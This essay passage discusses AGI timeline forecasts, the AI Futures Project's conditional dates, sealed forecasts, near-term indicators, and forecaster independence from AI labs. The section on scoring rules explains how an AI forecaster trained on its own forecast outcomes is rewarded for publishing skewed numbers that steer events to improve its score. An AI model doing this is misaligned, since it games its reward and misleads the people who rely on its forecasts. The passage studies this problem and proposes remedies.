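If the rule passes, progress is probably fast, so the chance of automated coding is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%, or 50%. If the rule doesn't pass, the chance is 32%. The rule lowers the chance whether progress is fast or slow, but comparing these two figures could suggest that it speeds AI up. To measure the rule's effect, a forecaster has to compare imposing it regardless of the pace of progress, which gives 35%, with not imposing it, which gives 50%. She has to say which comparison she means. A betting market that pays out only if the rule passes will tend towards 50% as the chance under the rule, rather than 35%.

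The AI Futures Project now makes its dates conditional. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates assumed AI would progress as fast as was technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. They admitted that their earlier documentation had implied that they allowed for such intervention, while some of them had been assuming there would be none. So when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, readers couldn't tell whether he had allowed for government intervention.

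The condition mattered more in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They defined this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In the same post they called for an industry-wide pause. Without the condition, a successful pause would have made the forecast look wrong.

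However, the condition is easy to lose, and it is missing from both the post's headline, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", and the similar remark by Kokotajlo that opens Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The condition is also vague. OpenAI had already paused some training twice by then, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that was "substantial". A condition such as "no leading company stops its largest training runs for more than three months in total" would be easier to check. The post also gives no matching date for a world that does slow down, which legislators would need to judge what a pause would achieve.

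### Scenarios, sealed forecasts and nearer indicators

**Branching scenarios** describe what might follow from each choice, as the two endings of *AI 2027* do. They help readers who would ignore a pair of percentages. But adding detail makes a story less likely to come true, as Lifland acknowledged in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). A story of ten events, each with an 80% chance given those before it, has about an 11% chance of coming true.

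Forecasters can still score a detailed scenario by comparing its predicted pace with actual progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the speed they had predicted. By July they thought it was nearer 75%. The estimate depends on how they combine the measures. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58–66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75–84%. They graded their own work, but they published enough numbers for others to repeat the exercise.

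**Sealed forecasts** can't affect anything through publication while their text is hidden. A forecaster publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from her text, and reveals the text after the forecast's date has passed. Nobody can work out the forecast from the code, and the code won't match if she later changes a word. She could use this method to test whether she can predict AI companies' 2028 spending without influencing it, but investors and governments couldn't use her forecast. She also has to register how many forecasts she has made, because she could otherwise seal ten and reveal only the best. Delaying publication also limits both a forecast's influence and its usefulness. AI Impacts' latest survey was 21 months old when it appeared, so it can't have influenced AI progress during those months, but it was also out of date.

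One design asks an AI system what will happen if nobody reads its answer, hides a random few of its answers, publishes the rest, and scores only the hidden ones. The system then can't improve its score by influencing readers. This suits a company that forecasts sales in hundreds of markets better than it suits forecasts of when AGI will arrive, which will happen only once. And if people do read an answer and act on it, the answer describes what would have happened if they hadn't read it.

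**Near-term indicators** give people less reason to react to a forecast and give forecasters quicker feedback. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and asked language models to estimate how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days produced work estimated at more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. A forecast of next year's figure is unlikely to persuade anyone to build a data centre. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time AI saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built differently.

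In August, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by at least 1.7 times in November. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times. They learned within three months that their model was probably wrong, whereas a forecast of AGI might have taken years to be proved wrong. However, METR would not have been surprised if the true overall figure were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times, and the model would not have been badly wrong if it were near the bottom of that range.

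Forecasters can also choose the wrong indicator. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, so forecasts built on METR's chart overstate what AI can do. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than such forecasts implied. He makes little use of Anthropic's data because Anthropic has released less of it.

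**Stating the assumed response** lets readers distinguish errors about how people react to forecasts from other errors. In the earlier investment example, the forecaster could publish "40%, but I'd expect only 20% if investors ignored all such forecasts". If the investment never comes, readers will know that she misjudged the investors' response. Forecasters rarely know the response well enough to do this, and stating it may itself change what investors do.

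The AI Futures Project has tried something similar with public opinion. *AI 2027* predicted how many Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem, and in August the project called this its biggest predictive error. The survey showed no increase, although the forecasters thought people were paying much more attention to AI than a year before, and they wondered whether they had chosen a bad measure. Because they had written down a number, they at least knew that this part of their story needed another look.

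### Scoring rules that reward steering

A scoring rule scores a forecaster based on her forecast and the outcome. The rule is proper if she gets the best score on average by reporting the probability she believes. Squared error is proper. A forecaster who believes an event has a 40% chance has an expected squared error of 0.24 if she says 40%, and 0.25 if she says 30% or 50%.

This works only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. Suppose each ten-point increase in a published forecast attracts enough investment to add two points to the chance of automated coding, so that the chance is f(p) = 0.24 + 0.2p when the forecast is p. The only self-consistent forecast is 30%, with an expected squared error of 0.210. If she publishes 23.3%, the chance becomes 28.7% and her expected squared error falls to 0.207. She improves her expected score by understating the chance by more than five points,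 which is a milder case of the steering described earlier.

If the self-consistent forecast were 70%, with the same strength of response, she would do best to publish 76.7%, after which the chance would be 71.3%. The rule pushes her away from 50% in both cases. In this example the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the chance it produces is

|p − f(p)| = α × |p − 0.5|

where α is the number of points that one point of forecast adds to the chance, here 0.2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that squared error never produces a larger gap than this.

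They also show that the problem isn't limited to squared error. For every strictly proper rule, meaning one under which any dishonest report worsens the expected score, there are response functions for which the best-scoring forecast is not self-consistent. If the response function is drawn at random from a wide class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. The response functions were random, so we can't tell from this how large the error would be for real forecasts of AI.

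For yes-or-no questions, a designer who knows the greatest possible influence of a forecast can, in theory, choose a proper scoring rule that keeps the error as small as she likes. But the rule has to penalize mistakes very unequally. Suppose a one-point change in the forecast can move the event's probability by at most half a point, and the forecast must be within about 0.7 points of the truth. The paper's rule must then penalize a small mistake near 67% about 360 times as heavily as the same mistake near 50%. Every rule with such a guarantee provably has a similar defect. With three or more outcomes, such as AGI before 2030, AGI later and no AGI, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

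A human forecaster would hardly notice the 0.003 she gains by steering in the example. Other rewards, such as fame, probably influence her more. The problem is more serious for an AI system that developers train on the results of its own forecasts, because training reinforces anything that lowers the error, even slightly.

Developers can avoid this with the repeated retraining described earlier, which treats the outcome's probability as fixed during each round. If the process converges, the resulting forecast is self-consistent. A prediction market gets close to the same result if each trader is too small to affect the outcome. A famous forecaster, however, could affect it if investors read her forecast.

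### The most accurate forecast or the one with the best effect

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a newspaper's AI system forecasts the chance of a bank run, and a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be correct once published. As with the investors who copied one another, accuracy gives no reason to prefer 10% to 90%, since both have an expected squared error of 0.09. Publishing 10% protects depositors and deceives nobody. Even someone who cares only about honesty can accept choosing a forecast for its effect here, provided that the forecaster can identify all three correct forecasts.

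The dispute concerns cases with a single self-consistent forecast. In the earlier example of a warning, a disaster had a 20% chance if nobody acted. The accurate forecast was 13.3%, but publishing 20% would have frightened people into lowering the chance to 10%. Someone who puts consequences first can argue that reducing the risk by another 3.3 points matters more than accuracy. She can add that no forecaster is neutral, since publishing 13.3% or staying silent also affects how many people die.

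Those who put accuracy first reply that people use a forecast for decisions the forecaster knows nothing about, such as setting insurance premiums or choosing which danger to address. They add that she has no mandate to decide how frightened the public should be. If she publishes a number she knows to be false in order to influence people, she also has to predict how they will respond, and she may cause harm if she gets that wrong.

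Inflating warnings can lose people's trust, which can cancel the benefit. Suppose people learn that the forecaster inflates her warnings by half, so they reduce each one by a third. When she publishes 20%, they hear 13.3%, and the chance of disaster is 13.3%, the same as if she had been honest and they had trusted her. If she then honestly publishes 13.3%, they hear 8.9% and take fewer precautions, and the chance of disaster rises to 15.6%. If people can't tell which forecasters inflate their warnings, they will discount honest forecasters' warnings by the same amount.

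Repeated alarms can erode trust even if each one was sincere. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, compared talk of AI doom to a looping sound that seems to rise in pitch forever. He proposed that people worried about AI should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 felt basically the same as in mid-2025. Setting a date in advance makes it harder to keep postponing that reconsideration. But he admitted he couldn't define "basically the same" precisely, so people could still disagree in 2028 about whether his condition had been met.

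A conditional forecast avoids much of the dispute. "20% if nobody acts" is true and as alarming as the inflated warning. The forecaster can then argue openly for action, as Lifland and colleagues did in November. Readers may still suspect that she chose dates to suit her argument, so she needs to explain how she reached them. The post by Lifland and colleagues gave results from several methods, ranging from early 2027 to mid-2028. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi agreed that timelines should be shorter but put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 slightly under 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting.

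Forecasters share responsibility for the effects of their forecasts with other people. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) argues that predictive systems that shape the world create new responsibilities for developers, deployers, regulators and policy-makers. It criticizes research on algorithmic fairness for concentrating on bias and discrimination and neglecting this problem. The same reasoning could extend to forecasts of AGI. An editor who cuts "if nobody slows down" from a headline changes the forecast's effect as much as its author does, and so does a company whose chatbot repeats the predicted date to millions of users.

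I'd judge any number that a forecaster presents as a probability by its accuracy alone. I'd let her choose what to forecast and when to publish it based on the effects she expects the forecast to have. If several forecasts are self-consistent, she could also choose which one to report on that basis, as long as she discloses that there were others.

### Planning around scenarios, and independence from the laboratories

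Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use forecasts to choose which futures to prepare for instead of debating exact probabilities. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan even if they think one is unlikely, and could prepare for early AGI in the same way. Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with measures that are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as developing the expertise to test AI models. Security rules should respond to what models have been shown to do, and help for workers should respond to observed job losses, but governments must build the systems for delivering that help in advance.

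Policy is less reflexive when the same decision holds across a wide range of probabilities. If a government would build a testing laboratory at any probability between 10% and 90%, a forecaster can't change its decision by moving from 40% to 45%. But officials still need probabilities. If preparing costs £1 billion and prevents a loss of £20 billion, it's worth doing only when the chance of needing it exceeds 5%. Sarma and colleagues concede that, without a threshold like this, people can use the risk of catastrophe to justify almost any precaution. Preparations may also help cause the outcome they are meant for, if a rival government sees a plan for an AI race and thinks the race has begun.

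They also suggest observable reasons to revise a plan, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. They advise against making the response automatic, because policy has changed little as AI passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, and officials can't foresee what each one will mean. That is sensible, but it lets officials explain away any trigger they find inconvenient.

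Their advice that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations they forecast is harder to follow. AI companies have a stake in optimistic forecasts, but they also hold the best evidence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to produce November's report, and Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish said could have helped competitors, according to Mother Jones. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders would need that analysis to judge whether the speed-up will continue.

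That report was the biggest reason the AI Futures Project moved its dates to 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of its forecasters, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. A company therefore decided how much the public could see of the evidence behind one of the year's most influential forecasts. METR's researchers saw the full evidence, so their conclusion may well be right, but outsiders can't check it.

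Independence doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In Todd's comparison, company leaders' forecasts were more accurate than those of superforecasters, who as a group have no stake in AI companies. Forecasters need to be financially independent of a company and free from its control over what they publish, but they can still use its data. A legal right to that data would protect their independence better than access by invitation. METR's access currently depends on company policy, though Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access. State laws and negotiations in Washington are slowly producing requirements for independent audits.
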